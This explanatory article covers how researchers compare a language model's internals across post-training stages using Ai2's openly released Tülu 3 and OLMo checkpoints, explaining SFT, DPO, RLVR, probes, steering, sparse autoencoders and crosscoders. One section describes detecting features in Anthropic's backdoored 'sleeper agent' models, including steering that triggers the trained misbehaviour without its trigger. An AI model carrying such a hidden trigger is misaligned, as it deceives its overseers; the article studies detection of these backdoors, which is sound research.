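# Tracking a language model's internals through post-training with openly released checkpoints

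## What the open releases contain and how the training stages work

Large language models are trained in two phases. In pretraining, a network learns to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) across trillions of tokens of text. This produces a base model, which continues documents but does not reliably answer questions. Post-training covers all later training and turns the base model into an assistant or a reasoning model. Developers usually run it in stages. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains the model to reproduce example responses, preference optimization trains it to favour better responses over worse ones, and reinforcement learning rewards responses that pass some check.

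Most developers who publish a model release only the final weights. A few groups also publish checkpoints, which are copies of the weights saved earlier in training. The most thorough is the non-profit Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), which has released the weights from the end of each post-training stage for its Tülu 3, OLMo 2 and OLMo 3 models, along with the training data and code. Researchers who study model internals use these checkpoints to find out when a refusal mechanism, a persona or a habit of flattery first appears, and what in the training might have caused it.

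A model's final weights are the sum of the base model's weights and the changes made by SFT, preference optimization, and reinforcement learning, so they alone cannot show which stage produced a given property. Suppose a finished model declines a dangerous request, and a researcher finds a vector in its activations that controls the refusal. The SFT data may have contained refusals to imitate, or the preference data may have ranked refusals above compliant answers. The base model may also have already represented the difference between harmful and harmless requests, so that post-training only had to connect it to an output. The final weights are consistent with all of these histories. They are also consistent with an early stage having created some other property that a later stage erased, which would leave no trace of it in the final model.

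Many well-known open models lack even a released base model, the starting point for post-training. Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025), in *Olmo 3*, note that this is true of Qwen 3 32B, a strong open-weight model from Alibaba. When checkpoints from each stage are available, a researcher can take the same measurement on each one and see where it changes. This comparison, a stage contrast, needs no new training. It shows which stage a change happened in, but not which of that stage's many datasets and settings caused it. To find the cause, someone has to start a new training run from a released checkpoint with one part of the recipe changed. The data and code matter as much as the weights for this kind of fork-and-retrain experiment.

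### Supervised fine-tuning

The data for SFT are pairs of a prompt $x$ and a response $y$. The loss is the one used in pretraining, usually counted only over the tokens of the response:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}} = -\sum_t \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Here $\pi_\theta$ is the model with weights $\theta$, and the loss falls as the model gives more probability to each token of the example. The loss weights every token equally, so training pushes the model to imitate everything in the text, whether it is a correct answer, an apologetic opening, a way of checking one's work or a political slant.

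Other models wrote most of the training examples for the reasoning branch of OLMo 3. Ettinger and colleagues took reasoning traces and answers for mathematics, code and instruction following largely from QwQ-32B, an Alibaba reasoning model, and those for chat and safety prompts from DeepSeek R1. The 7-billion-parameter (7B) model trained on 2,268,468 examples, of which 89,642, or about 4%, came from safety datasets. The team filtered out examples that mentioned other developers and reasoning that reflected "Chinese political values", and it added 290 prompts about the model's own identity. A persona that appears at this stage could therefore come from a teacher model, the filters or the identity prompts, and knowing when it appeared would not be enough to tell which.

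### Direct preference optimization

Direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, needs two responses to each prompt: a chosen one, $y_c$, and a rejected one, $y_r$. It also needs a reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, normally a frozen copy of the SFT checkpoint. The loss for one pair is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\big(\hat r(x,y_c) - \hat r(x,y_r)\big), \qquad \hat r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

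where $\sigma$ is the logistic function and $\beta$ a positive constant. The quantity $\hat r$ is the implicit reward. It measures how much more likely a response has become than it was under the reference.

The DPO formula is derived from an older objective, which is to maximize a reward minus $\beta$ times the model's divergence from the reference. The optimal model under that objective has the form $\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\exp(r(x,y)/\beta)$. Solving for the reward gives $\beta \log(\pi^*/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ plus a term that depends only on the prompt. The standard model of preferences sets the probability that $y_c$ beats $y_r$ to $\sigma$ of the difference in their rewards. Both responses share a prompt, so the extra term cancels and DPO doesn't need a separate reward model.

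At the start of training the policy equals the reference, so both implicit rewards are zero and the loss is $\log 2$, about 0.693. If the model then doubles the probability of the chosen response and halves that of the rejected one, with $\beta = 0.1$, the margin between the rewards is about 0.139 and the loss falls to about 0.626. The loss depends only on this margin, so it can fall even if the chosen response becomes less likely, as long as the probability of the rejected one falls by a larger factor.

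DPO therefore pushes the model toward whatever distinguishes the chosen responses from the rejected ones, including differences nobody meant to teach. Length is the clearest documented case. In the unfiltered preference data for OLMo 3 Instruct, the 80th percentile of the length difference was 538 tokens for pairs ranked by a GPT judge and 564 for pairs that combined a large model's response with a small model's. Ettinger and colleagues report that models often learn this bias along with the intended signal, so they capped the difference at 100 tokens in the chat and multi-turn data. A difference in deference or emotional tone would enter the loss in the same way, but counting tokens would not reveal it.

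### Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards

Neither SFT nor DPO, in this form, has the model learn from text it is producing at that moment. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) does. The data are prompts with some means of checking a response, and one round goes as follows. The model samples a group of $G$ responses to a prompt. A verifier gives each response $y_i$ a reward $R_i$. Each response then gets an advantage, its reward minus the average of its group:

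$$A_i = R_i - \frac{1}{G}\sum_{j=1}^{G} R_j$$

If two responses out of eight pass, each of the two has an advantage of 0.75 and each failure one of −0.25. If all eight pass, or all fail, every advantage is zero and the group teaches nothing. The OLMo 3 code throws such groups out and keeps drawing prompts until the batch is full. The update then makes every token of a successful response more likely and every token of a failed one less likely, by maximizing for each token

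$$\min\big(w_{i,t}A_i,\ \text{clip}(w_{i,t},\,1-\varepsilon_{\text{low}},\,1+\varepsilon_{\text{high}})\,A_i\big)$$

where $w_{i,t}$ is the token's probability under the current weights divided by its probability under the slightly older weights that the round began from. The clipping stops any single update from going too far. A further factor corrects for small numerical differences between the software that generates text and the software that trains.

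Two features of this design affect how the stage can change a model's internals. First, all tokens in a response share one advantage, so a verbal habit that happens to accompany correct answers is rewarded as much as the step that made the answer correct. Second, Ettinger and colleagues dropped the penalty on divergence from the starting model, which the Tülu 3 version of RLVR still had. Nothing in the objective of OLMo 3's reinforcement learning therefore pulls the model back to where it started, whereas DPO's loss includes the reference model throughout training.

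Not all of the rewards are verifiable, despite the name. For mathematics, a program compares the answer with a reference; for code, it runs tests; and for instruction following, it checks stated constraints, such as a required format. But about a fifth of the prompts in the Think branch's reinforcement learning data (21,387 of 104,869) are general chat, for which a language model (Qwen3 32B by default) scores the response between 0 and 1, sometimes using a reference answer. Another model's judgments therefore influence this stage too. Including the model-scored chat data appears to matter. When the team trained on instruction following alone, scores on that skill rose while scores on AlpacaEval, a test of general chat quality, fell. The mixed run kept both up.

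The effect of a stage also depends on what came before it. In a fork-and-retrain experiment on the 7B Think model, Ettinger and colleagues ran 1,000 steps of RLVR once from the SFT checkpoint and once from the DPO checkpoint. The score on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, fell from 45.8 to 42.7 in the run from SFT and rose from 48.6 to 50.2 in the run from DPO. These are single evaluation runs on a noisy benchmark (the standard deviation between runs is about 1.5 points), so the difference in sign is only suggestive. Still, the released checkpoints show the effect of reinforcement learning only on a model that has already been through DPO.

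### Tülu 3, OLMo 2 and OLMo 3

Lambert and colleagues at Ai2 released Tülu 3 in 2024 as an open post-training recipe. It starts from Meta's Llama 3.1 base model and runs through SFT, DPO and RLVR, a term the Tülu 3 team coined. Ai2 published the model after each stage. But Meta did not publish Llama's pretraining data, so if a property is already present in the Llama base, researchers can't search the pretraining documents for its origin.

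OLMo 2 closes that gap because Ai2 pretrained the models itself on public data. It then post-trained them with a recipe adapted from Tülu 3. Most of the preference data in both families came from a pipeline in which a pool of different models answers each prompt and a language model judge ranks the answers.

OLMo 3, which Ai2 released in November 2025 at 7B and 32B parameters, splits into branches. Think writes out a long reasoning trace before it answers, while Instruct answers directly. Each has its own SFT, DPO and RLVR stages and its own data. RL-Zero, at 7B only, applies RLVR to the base model without prior SFT or DPO. It has separate runs for mathematics, code, instruction following and general chat, plus a mixed run. The Think branch's DPO data pairs chosen responses from a strong Qwen3 model with rejected responses from a weak one, a method called delta learning.

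| | Tülu 3 | OLMo 2 | OLMo 3 and 3.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | Llama 3.1, from Meta | Ai2's own | Ai2's own |
| Stage endpoints | SFT, DPO, final | SFT, DPO, final | SFT, DPO, final for Think and for Instruct; RL-Zero runs |
| Checkpoints within pretraining | None from Meta | Public | Public, also for midtraining and long-context training |
| Pretraining data | Undisclosed | Public | Public (Dolma 3) |
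| Post-training data | SFT examples, preference pairs, RL prompts | SFT examples, preference pairs, RL prompts | SFT examples, preference pairs, RL prompts (Dolci) |
| Post-training code | Open Instruct | Open Instruct | Open Instruct; OLMo-core for SFT |

Checkpoints from within a post-training stage are less clearly documented. Ai2's *Model Card for Olmo-3.1-32B-Instruct-SFT* describes intermediate checkpoints named by training step and gives `step_1375` as an example. Ai2's card for the 7B Think model gives the same example, which looks like shared template text, so it is safer to list a repository's revisions before planning a study around these checkpoints. For the base model, by contrast, Ai2 uses separate naming schemes for checkpoints from pretraining, midtraining (a shorter run on selected, higher-quality data) and training on long documents.

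Outside groups have begun to fill the gaps by rerunning Ai2's recipe. *OLMo-3-7B-Think-SFT Training Checkpoints* offers 20 checkpoints, spaced most closely at the beginning, when the model changes fastest. cbai-eval-awareness' *OLMo-3-32B SFT* covers only the first 100 steps of the 32B Think SFT, at intervals of 25. These reruns are useful for estimating when changes occur during training, but they may not match Ai2's run internally. The 7B group used language-model judges to compare its result with the official model, and two models can get equally good scores from a judge and still differ internally.

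The list of artifacts at the start of the OLMo 3 paper includes the prompts, code and training logs, but not the reinforcement-learning rollouts, which are the responses that the model sampled and the verifier scored during training. Without the rollouts, researchers can't look up which habits went along with high reward. They can sample again from the checkpoint where the stage began, but the model's responses changed as it trained, so new samples reproduce only the earliest rollouts.

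Developers other than Ai2 also publish their data. Ettinger and colleagues count Stanford's Marin, the Swiss model Apertus and LLM360's K2-V2 among fully open models. SmolLM3, another open model, went through SFT and preference tuning but no reinforcement learning. Comparing stages within a model family requires the weights from the end of each post-training stage, so open data alone is not enough.

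Two facts complicate comparisons between training stages, even with OLMo 3. First, the base model has seen more than ordinary text. Its midtraining data deliberately included instruction data and reasoning traces, some of them from QwQ and Google's Gemini models. Assistant-like behaviour in the "base" checkpoint therefore may not come from web text, and the midtraining checkpoints are the place to check. RL-Zero inherits the same exposure, although it never goes through SFT. Second, the released Think SFT model is a weighted average of two checkpoints trained at different learning rates, so its exact weights never occurred during training.

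### Where OLMo 3 Instruct starts

Ai2's pages can easily be misread as saying that the 32B Instruct SFT model was made by running SFT on the base model with the Instruct data, which is wrong. The model's card has a table with a column for each branch, and the Instruct column lists the base model directly above Instruct SFT. The automatic "model tree" on the same page also names the base model as the parent. In its launch post, *Olmo 3*, Ai2 calls Instruct a post-train of the base model.

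Ettinger and colleagues started the Instruct SFT run from the Think SFT checkpoint to give the model what they call a "warm-start". The order is therefore base, Think SFT, Instruct SFT, Instruct DPO, final Instruct. OpenEuroLLM's *OLMo-3-7B-Instruct-SFT Training Checkpoints*, an independent re-run of the 7B stage, is documented as starting from step 42,856 of Think SFT, "not from the base model".

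This complicates comparisons between stages. A researcher might find that some internal direction is stronger in Instruct SFT than in the base model, and search the Instruct SFT dataset for the cause. The cause may not be in that dataset at all, because between those two checkpoints the model also trained for two epochs on more than two million reasoning examples, written mostly by QwQ-32B and DeepSeek R1. In OpenEuroLLM's version, the Instruct run takes 3,252 steps, and the Think run before it took about thirteen times as many. Batch sizes may differ, so the step counts are only a rough guide to how much each run changed the model, but it would be rash to ignore the longer run.

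With a measurement $m$ at all three points, the change separates into its parts:

$$m_{\text{Instruct SFT}} - m_{\text{base}} = (m_{\text{Think SFT}} - m_{\text{base}}) + (m_{\text{Instruct SFT}} - m_{\text{Think SFT}})$$

The two training runs can change the model in opposite directions. At 7B, the Think SFT model scores 69.6 on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, while the Instruct SFT model trained from it scores 6.7. On Ai2's safety benchmarks, the score rises from 65.8 to 89.5. An internal feature tied to long reasoning could rise steeply during Think SFT and fall back during Instruct SFT, in which case comparing the base model with the Instruct SFT model would show little or no change.

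Ettinger and colleagues report that Instruct SFT checkpoints answer briefly, "with no remnants of thinking traces", so their outputs don't reveal the earlier Think SFT run either. That run still improves benchmark results. An intermediate 7B checkpoint averaged 47.8 with Think SFT first and 44.5 without it. Most of the gain came in mathematics, code, science questions and instruction following, while the AlpacaEval score hardly changed. This comparison exists only at 7B. Ai2 says it applied the 7B recipe to the 32B model, which implies that the 32B model also started from Think SFT.

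The training data listed on the model card only partly matches the paper. Under the SFT stage, the card lists the Think SFT dataset next to the Instruct one, which fits the actual training history. But it also lists the Think datasets under DPO and RLVR, and the paper describes no such steps on the Instruct branch. The card seems to reuse text from the Think models, so the paper is the better authority here.

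A smaller uncertainty is whether the published Instruct DPO checkpoint is the one the final Instruct model was trained from. The team ran reinforcement learning from two DPO candidates, one with the best average score and one that did better in informal hands-on testing, and then picked the final model from the results. Anyone comparing the two published checkpoints should check this first.

### From OLMo 3 Think to OLMo 3.1 Think

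In December 2025 Ai2 added a set of models labelled 3.1, which extend the OLMo 3 release in different ways. OLMo 3.1 Instruct 32B is the first Instruct model at that size. The 3.1 RL-Zero models for mathematics and code come from longer and more stable training runs. Ai2 made OLMo 3.1 Think 32B by resuming OLMo 3 Think 32B's reinforcement learning run for 21 more days on 224 processors, with further passes over the same prompts.

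The original release stopped at step 750 and the 3.1 release at step 2,300. The team stopped there because it lacked computing power, and scores had not yet levelled off. These two checkpoints are about the cleanest pair in the releases for studying internals, because they come from one run with the same dataset and starting point and differ only in the amount of reinforcement learning. Ettinger and colleagues report the following changes in scores for the 32B Think lineage.

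| Benchmark | SFT | DPO | OLMo 3 Think | OLMo 3.1 Think |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 (mathematics) | 66.2 | 70.7 | 72.5 | 78.1 |
| IFBench (instruction following) | 37.0 | 34.4 | 47.6 | 68.1 |
| AlpacaEval 2 (chat) | 69.1 | 78.6 | 74.2 | 69.1 |
| Safety | 64.8 | 65.3 | 68.8 | 83.6 |

AlpacaEval rose by more than nine points during DPO, then fell back to its SFT score of 69.1 during reinforcement learning. Someone who had only the SFT model and the 3.1 model would see the same score for both and conclude that nothing had changed.

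The safety score rises by almost 15 points between step 750 and step 2,300, even though the reinforcement learning data have no safety category. The paper's text does not discuss the rise and describes most benchmarks outside mathematics, reasoning and instruction following as largely unchanged. Some of the chat prompts come from the Tülu 3 SFT collection, which includes safety prompts, so the judge's scores on those may have contributed. Longer training on exact instructions may also have changed how the model handles harmful requests. The benchmark cannot distinguish between these explanations, but both checkpoints and the prompts are public and could be used to test them.

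## How to compare a model's internals before and after a stage

Benchmark scores, such as the safety score that rose between the two OLMo 3 Think releases, measure a model's outputs. To learn what changed inside the model, researchers compare activations, the numbers the network computes while processing text. Every checkpoint in a lineage has the same architecture and descends from the same weights, so researchers can run identical prompts through each one and compare the resulting activations.

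All of these models are transformers, which carry one vector per token through a series of layers. Each layer computes a result from these vectors and adds it to them, and researchers call the running sum the residual stream. In the 7B OLMo models, each vector has 4,096 entries. Below, $h_\ell(x)$ is the residual-stream vector at layer $\ell$ for one chosen token of a text $x$. This is usually the last token of the prompt, because the model predicts the first token of its response from that position.

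*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) describes two ways to read such vectors. With directions and probes, a researcher starts from a concept, such as harmfulness, and looks for whatever in the network corresponds to it. With sparse autoencoders, the researcher first breaks the activations into parts and then works out what each part does.

### Directions and cosine similarity

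Many properties of a text correspond roughly to a direction in activation space, so that texts with the property lie further along one vector than texts without it. The simplest way to find the vector is to collect a set of texts with the property, $D_+$, and a set without it, $D_-$, and subtract the averages:

$$v_\ell = \frac{1}{|D_+|}\sum_{x \in D_+} h_\ell(x) \;-\; \frac{1}{|D_-|}\sum_{x \in D_-} h_\ell(x)$$

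This difference in means cancels whatever the two sets have in common and keeps every difference between them, including unintended ones. If the harmful prompts in a study are also longer than the harmless ones, $v_\ell$ is partly a length direction. Persona vectors, covered in a later section, are also differences in means, between responses that express a trait and responses that suppress it.

Computing $v_\ell$ at two checkpoints gives two vectors, and their cosine similarity measures how well they line up regardless of length:

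$$\cos(u,v) = \frac{u \cdot v}{\lVert u \rVert\, \lVert v \rVert}$$

Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for perpendicular ones and −1 for opposite ones. Even small values can be meaningful in high-dimensional spaces, because two random vectors in $d$ dimensions have an average cosine of zero with a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt{d}$, which for 4,096 dimensions is 1/64, or about 0.016. A cosine of 0.3 between the SFT and DPO versions of a direction is therefore about 19 standard deviations above chance, but the direction has still largely changed. The angle between the two versions is about 73 degrees, and only 9% of one vector's squared length (the square of the cosine) lies along the other.

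The figure of 0.016 is also based on activations spreading evenly over all dimensions. In practice, a few dimensions of the residual stream usually carry very large values, which can push the cosine of two unrelated directions well above 0.016. A better baseline is the cosine between directions computed with shuffled labels, or for unrelated properties, on the same two checkpoints. The cosine between directions from two halves of the prompt set at a single checkpoint gives a ceiling. If that cosine is 0.9, then 0.88 between checkpoints is not evidence of change.

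### Frozen and refitted probes

A linear probe is a small classifier that predicts a property from the activations. It has a weight vector $w$ and an offset $b$, and its output is $\sigma(w \cdot h_\ell(x) + b)$, where $\sigma$ is the same function as in the DPO loss. The researcher fits $w$ and $b$ to labelled examples, then tests the probe on examples that weren't used for training.

There are two ways to use a probe across stages. A frozen probe keeps the weights it learned at one checkpoint and tests whether the old readout still works at a later one. A refitted probe learns new weights at each checkpoint and tests whether the information is linearly available there at all. Suppose a probe for harmful prompts scores 95% on the SFT checkpoint, and the same frozen probe scores 60% on the DPO checkpoint. If a refitted probe scores 95% on the DPO checkpoint, DPO kept the information but changed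 how the model represents it. If the refitted probe also scores only 60%, the information is no longer linearly available, at least at that layer.

A frozen probe's accuracy can also drop to chance when a stage shifts all activations by the same amount. Every score may then land on one side of the probe's threshold, even though harmful prompts still score higher than harmless ones. Such a shift doesn't change the area under the ROC curve (AUROC), which is the probability that a random positive example scores higher than a random negative one.

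Refitting has the opposite weakness, since a fresh probe may find information that the model never uses. Sharkey and colleagues warn that probes detect correlations rather than causal variables. To show that a direction matters for behaviour, researchers have to change it and see how the output changes.

### Steering and the transfer test

Steering adds a direction to the residual stream while the model generates text. If a researcher adds a politeness direction and the responses become more polite, the direction has at least some causal influence. The plain version adds a fixed vector, $h + \alpha v$, but a comparison between checkpoints should scale the push to the size of the activations at that layer and token:

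$$h'_\ell = h_\ell + \alpha\, \lVert h_\ell \rVert\, \frac{v_\ell}{\lVert v_\ell \rVert}$$

Suppose that activations at some layer have a typical length of 50 after SFT and 100 after DPO. Adding a vector of length 10, perpendicular to the activation, turns it by about 11 degrees in the SFT model and about 6 degrees in the DPO model. The DPO model would seem harder to steer, and a researcher might conclude that preference training had weakened the mechanism, even though the push was only half as large relative to the activation. With the scaled formula, $\alpha = 0.2$ means the same relative push in both models. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) found this kind of growth in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, where the chat version of Google's Gemma 2 2B had larger activation norms than the base version. A random vector of the same length is a useful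 control, because a strong enough push in any direction disrupts the output.

In a transfer test, a researcher extracts a steering direction from a checkpoint at one stage and applies it to a checkpoint at another. The checkpoints must come from the same lineage, because separately pretrained models don't share coordinates. The test can help show whether SFT built a representation or used an existing one, which the final weights alone leave unclear. For example, a researcher might extract a direction that separates harmful from harmless prompts in the base model. If adding it to the base model changes little, but adding it to the SFT model produces refusals, then the base model already represented the distinction and SFT connected it to an output. If only the SFT model's own direction works, SFT either built a new representation or rotated the old one, and the cosine between the two directions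 helps show which.

If a direction from the earlier model fails to steer the later model, that result means little unless the later model is also steered with its own direction at the same strength. If that fails too, the problem may be steering at that layer rather than the transfer.

### Sparse autoencoders and feature numbers

Directions and probes find only what the researcher thought to look for. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) instead learns a dictionary of vectors $d_j$ from the activations and rewrites each activation as a sum of a few of them:

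$$f(h) = \mathrm{ReLU}(W h + c), \qquad \tilde h = \sum_j f_j(h)\, d_j + b$$

Here $f_j(h)$ measures how strongly entry $j$ is active, and most of these values are zero for any given token. Training keeps the reconstruction $\tilde h$ close to $h$ while limiting how many entries are active. Ideally, each entry, or feature, then responds to one recognizable thing, such as LaTeX code or apologies.

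If you train a separate SAE on each stage, feature 512 in one won't generally correspond to feature 512 in the other, because a feature's number is only its place in a list. Reordering the list gives exactly the same loss, and training runs with different random starting points end up with different orders. The two SAEs may also divide concepts differently, with one using a single feature for something the other splits into four. Matching features by the cosine similarity of their vectors helps, but a feature without a match may be new to the model or may just reflect a different split.

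One workaround is to train a single SAE and keep it frozen for all checkpoints, as in Fixed-SAE Track, which the section on reinforcement learning covers. Each feature then keeps the same number across checkpoints. But a frozen SAE has no features for anything that a later stage created, so it can show old features growing or fading but not new ones appearing.

### Crosscoders and their artifacts

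In October 2024 Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*, proposed training one dictionary on two models at once. A crosscoder reads the activations of both models for the same text and computes one shared set of feature strengths $f_j(x)$. Each feature has two vectors, one for rebuilding each model's activations. For an earlier model A and a later model B:

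$$\tilde h^A(x) = \sum_j f_j(x)\, d_j^A + b^A, \qquad \tilde h^B(x) = \sum_j f_j(x)\, d_j^B + b^B$$

If feature $j$ is useless for rebuilding model A, training should shrink $d_j^A$ toward zero. The relative lengths of the two vectors then show which model a feature belongs to:

$$\Delta_j = \frac{1}{2}\left(1 + \frac{\lVert d_j^B \rVert - \lVert d_j^A \rVert}{\max(\lVert d_j^B \rVert, \lVert d_j^A \rVert)}\right)$$

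The value is 0.5 when the two vectors are equally long, 0.75 when A's vector is half as long as B's, and 1 when A's vector is zero. Minder and colleagues classed features above 0.9 as exclusive to the chat model, those below 0.1 as exclusive to the base model, and those from 0.4 to 0.6 as shared.

Minder and colleagues showed that a value near 1 often isn't proof that fine-tuning created the feature, because the original crosscoders had a flaw in their sparsity penalty, which was the sum of $f_j(x)\,(\lVert d_j^A \rVert + \lVert d_j^B \rVert)$ over all features. Shorter vectors reduce the penalty, so when a feature contributes less to model A than to model B, training can shrink $d_j^A$ to zero even though the concept is present in A, a problem they call Complete Shrinkage.

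The penalty is also the same for one shared feature as for two exclusive features, one in each model, that fire on the same texts. A concept common to both models can therefore look like one feature that vanished and another that appeared, an error they call Latent Decoupling. They found such pairs, with vectors that had a cosine similarity of 1.

To catch both errors, they took each feature labelled chat-only and found the scaling factor, $\beta$, that makes it best fit the base model's activations, then did the same for the chat model. If the base model's $\beta$ divided by the chat model's is near zero, the feature is specific to the chat model. If the ratio is near one, the feature is equally present in both. Repeating the calculation on the part of the base activations that the crosscoder failed to reconstruct reveals shrinkage, and repeating it on the part that the crosscoder did reconstruct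 reveals decoupling. Most of the 3,176 features that the original type of crosscoder labelled chat-only in Gemma 2 2B had one problem or the other.

The remedy is the BatchTopK crosscoder, which replaces the penalty with a limit on the number of active features. It keeps only the strongest, about 100 per input in the experiments, and sets the rest to zero. Without the penalty, nothing pushes vectors toward zero length, and the limit discourages using two features for one concept. The resulting chat-only features were nearly free of both errors. They included features for false information, personal questions to the model and several kinds of refusal.

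The number of "new" features in earlier crosscoder results is therefore probably too high. Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues reported a related symptom in *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing*. Features exclusive to one model tended to fire often and on several unrelated things.

### Stage-wise model diffing

Another method from 2024 solves the numbering problem by continuing to train the same SAE. In *Stage-Wise Model Diffing*, Bricken, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues start with an SAE trained on the original model and ordinary data, then fine-tune it. Feature 512 keeps its number during fine-tuning, while its vector changes direction.

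The team adapts the SAE from the original model and data to the fine-tuned model and data by two routes. One introduces the new data first and then the new model, and the other reverses the order. For each feature, the team computes the cosine between its vector before and after the second step of each route. A feature that turns a lot in both second steps depends on the new model even after the SAE has adapted to the new data, and on the new data even after the SAE has adapted to the new model.

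The test cases were "sleeper agents", models that Anthropic had trained to misbehave when a trigger appears in the prompt. In one of them, 169 of 256,000 features had cosines below 0.7 on both routes. A language model was given the texts that activate each feature, and it flagged 12% of the 169 as related to the trained behaviour, against 4% of a random sample. Steering with one such feature produced the bad behaviour without the trigger. Switching off that feature did not remove the behaviour when the trigger was present, but switching off between 10 and 200 related features did.

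In a control experiment, the team repeated the procedure with an ordinary pretrained model in place of the sleeper agent, so that only the data contained the behaviour. The flagged share in the low-cosine region was even higher, at 17%, but these features mostly responded to single words, and steering with them had no effect. The method is therefore sensitive but not specific, and its candidates need a causal test. It can also pick up drift, a general rotation of the activations that doesn't change the model's behaviour. Because the method requires the fine-tuning data, usually only the developer can use it, except on open families such as OLMo.

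### A property that is easy to read but acts nonlinearly

Adding one direction at one layer can mislead if the combined effect of several layers differs from the sum of their separate effects. Bigoulaeva, Rohweder and colleagues (2026), in *Patches of Nonlinearity*, found such a case in the base, SFT and DPO checkpoints of OLMo 2 at 1B and 7B. They gave a model an instruction and a query, such as an instruction to state whether an animal can fly, followed by the animal's name, and saved the residual-stream vectors at the last token of the instruction. They then ran the query after a meaningless filler token, overwrote the filler's vector with the saved one at one or two layers, and measured the change in the correct answer's reciprocal rank among the model's possible next tokens, where first place counts 1, second place 1/2 and so on.

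A linear probe could identify from these "instruction vectors" which task an instruction described, with more than 98% accuracy across 200 rewordings of each instruction. But Bigoulaeva and colleagues call the vectors superadditive, meaning that their combined effect is larger than the sum of their separate effects. In the 1B base model, restoring layers 4 and 8 together raised the score on the flying task by 0.17, while no single layer raised it by more than 0.06.

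Their appendix supports the weaker claim that layers interact nonlinearly. On the antonym task, restoring layer 3 alone in the 1B DPO model raised the score by 0.11 and layer 0 alone by 0.10, but restoring both raised it by only 0.07, less than either alone. A direction that has no effect when a researcher steers at one layer may still matter in combination with other layers, so a null result at one layer is weak evidence that a stage removed a mechanism.

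The study also makes an easy mistake about how its checkpoints are related. It describes the DPO model as trained without SFT, and so treats the two checkpoints as alternatives, but in Ai2's recipe DPO starts from the SFT checkpoint. Differences between the two columns of results therefore show what DPO changed after SFT, not what it would have done in place of SFT.

### From a difference between stages to its cause

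Comparing a model's internals before and after a stage doesn't identify what caused a difference, however good the measurement is, because several things change at once. SFT and DPO differ in their data, objective, starting model, learning rate and number of steps.

The chat format also changes between the base model and SFT. Prompts for chat models are wrapped in a template that marks whose turn it is, and that template may be rare in the base model's training data. Minder and colleagues found that many chat-specific features are active on template tokens, so a measurement at the last prompt token may reflect a response to the template. Running every checkpoint with and without the template shows how much of a difference between checkpoints comes from the format.

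Five designs narrow down the cause, and each demands more work than the one above it.

| Design | What it can rule out | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Stage contrast | That the change happened in another stage | Data, objective, stage order and format |
| Curve within a stage | That the internal change came too late to cause the behaviour | Which part of the recipe drove both |
| Fork-and-retrain | That the parts held fixed explain the difference between runs | Whether the result holds from another starting point |
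| Data swap | That the objective or stage order explains the difference | Which property of the data matters |
| Replication in a second pipeline | That one base model or dataset explains the result | Recipes nobody has tested |

Plotting how a measurement changes during a stage requires checkpoints from within that stage, like those from the reruns of Ai2's SFT. If a direction strengthens only after the behaviour has changed, the strengthening can't have caused the change. A jump in the first hundred steps suggests that the model is picking up format or tone, while a slow rise is consistent with a property that depends on many examples.

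In a fork-and-retrain experiment, the researcher controls what differs between runs. For example, the comparison of RLVR from the SFT and DPO checkpoints of OLMo 3 varied only the starting point. Such an experiment needs a rerun of the original recipe as its control, ideally with several random seeds, because the released checkpoint may differ from any new run for reasons unrelated to the change.

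A data swap is a fork that changes only the data. A researcher might keep the prompts, objective and number of steps but replace one teacher model's responses with another's. The reverse experiment keeps the data and changes the objective. For example, running SFT on only the chosen responses from a DPO dataset shows how much of DPO's effect comes from the content of those responses and how much from the contrast with the rejected ones.

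Replication is most convincing when the second pipeline shares little with the first. OLMo 2 reuses much of the Tülu 3 recipe, so a finding that holds in both is not specific to the Llama base model but could still come from Ai2's data.

### A comparison of six alignment algorithms

Changing the objective while holding the data fixed is hard to do well. In *Mechanistic Analysis of Alignment Algorithms in Language Models*, Sinha, Garg and colleagues (2026) applied six algorithms to each of three models: Llama 3.2 3B, Qwen3 4B and SmolLM3 3B. The algorithms were DPO; SimPO, a variant of DPO without a reference model; ORPO, which adds a preference term to the SFT loss; KTO, which learns from single responses labelled good or bad; and two reinforcement learning methods, PPO and GRPO. The preference data came from versions of one dataset, UltraFeedback, and all runs trained small add-on matrices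 (LoRA) of the same size. The researchers then refitted a linear probe on every resulting model to tell chosen from rejected responses. Accuracy at each model's best layer was as follows:

| Training | Llama 3.2 3B | Qwen3 4B | SmolLM3 3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 84.4% | 89.0% | 76.6% |
| DPO | 80.3% | 84.7% | 76.7% |
| SimPO | 84.6% | 89.1% | 76.6% |
| ORPO | 78.6% | 85.4% | 76.9% |
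| PPO | 84.7% | 89.0% | 76.6% |
| GRPO | 94.6% | 94.8% | 81.8% |
| KTO | 95.8% | 97.0% | 92.2% |

Sinha and colleagues conclude that KTO and GRPO make preferences easier to read from the activations, that PPO and SimPO have little effect, and that DPO and ORPO make preferences harder to read in two of the three models. Several design details weaken this ranking. All three starting models had already been through post-training, so the results describe an extra round of preference training. KTO used its own version of the dataset, with separate responses instead of pairs. According to the appendix, each algorithm's probe examples came from its matching version, so KTO's high scores may partly reflect an easier test. ORPO's learning rate was ten times that of DPO, and the Llama model it produced was broken, with its score on a chat benchmark falling from 6.33 to 2.12. Weaker features in such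 a model may reflect damage rather than anything particular to ORPO's objective.

The SAE results are even harder to rely on, because the paper reports a dictionary of 4,096 entries but tracks feature number 15,132 in Llama.

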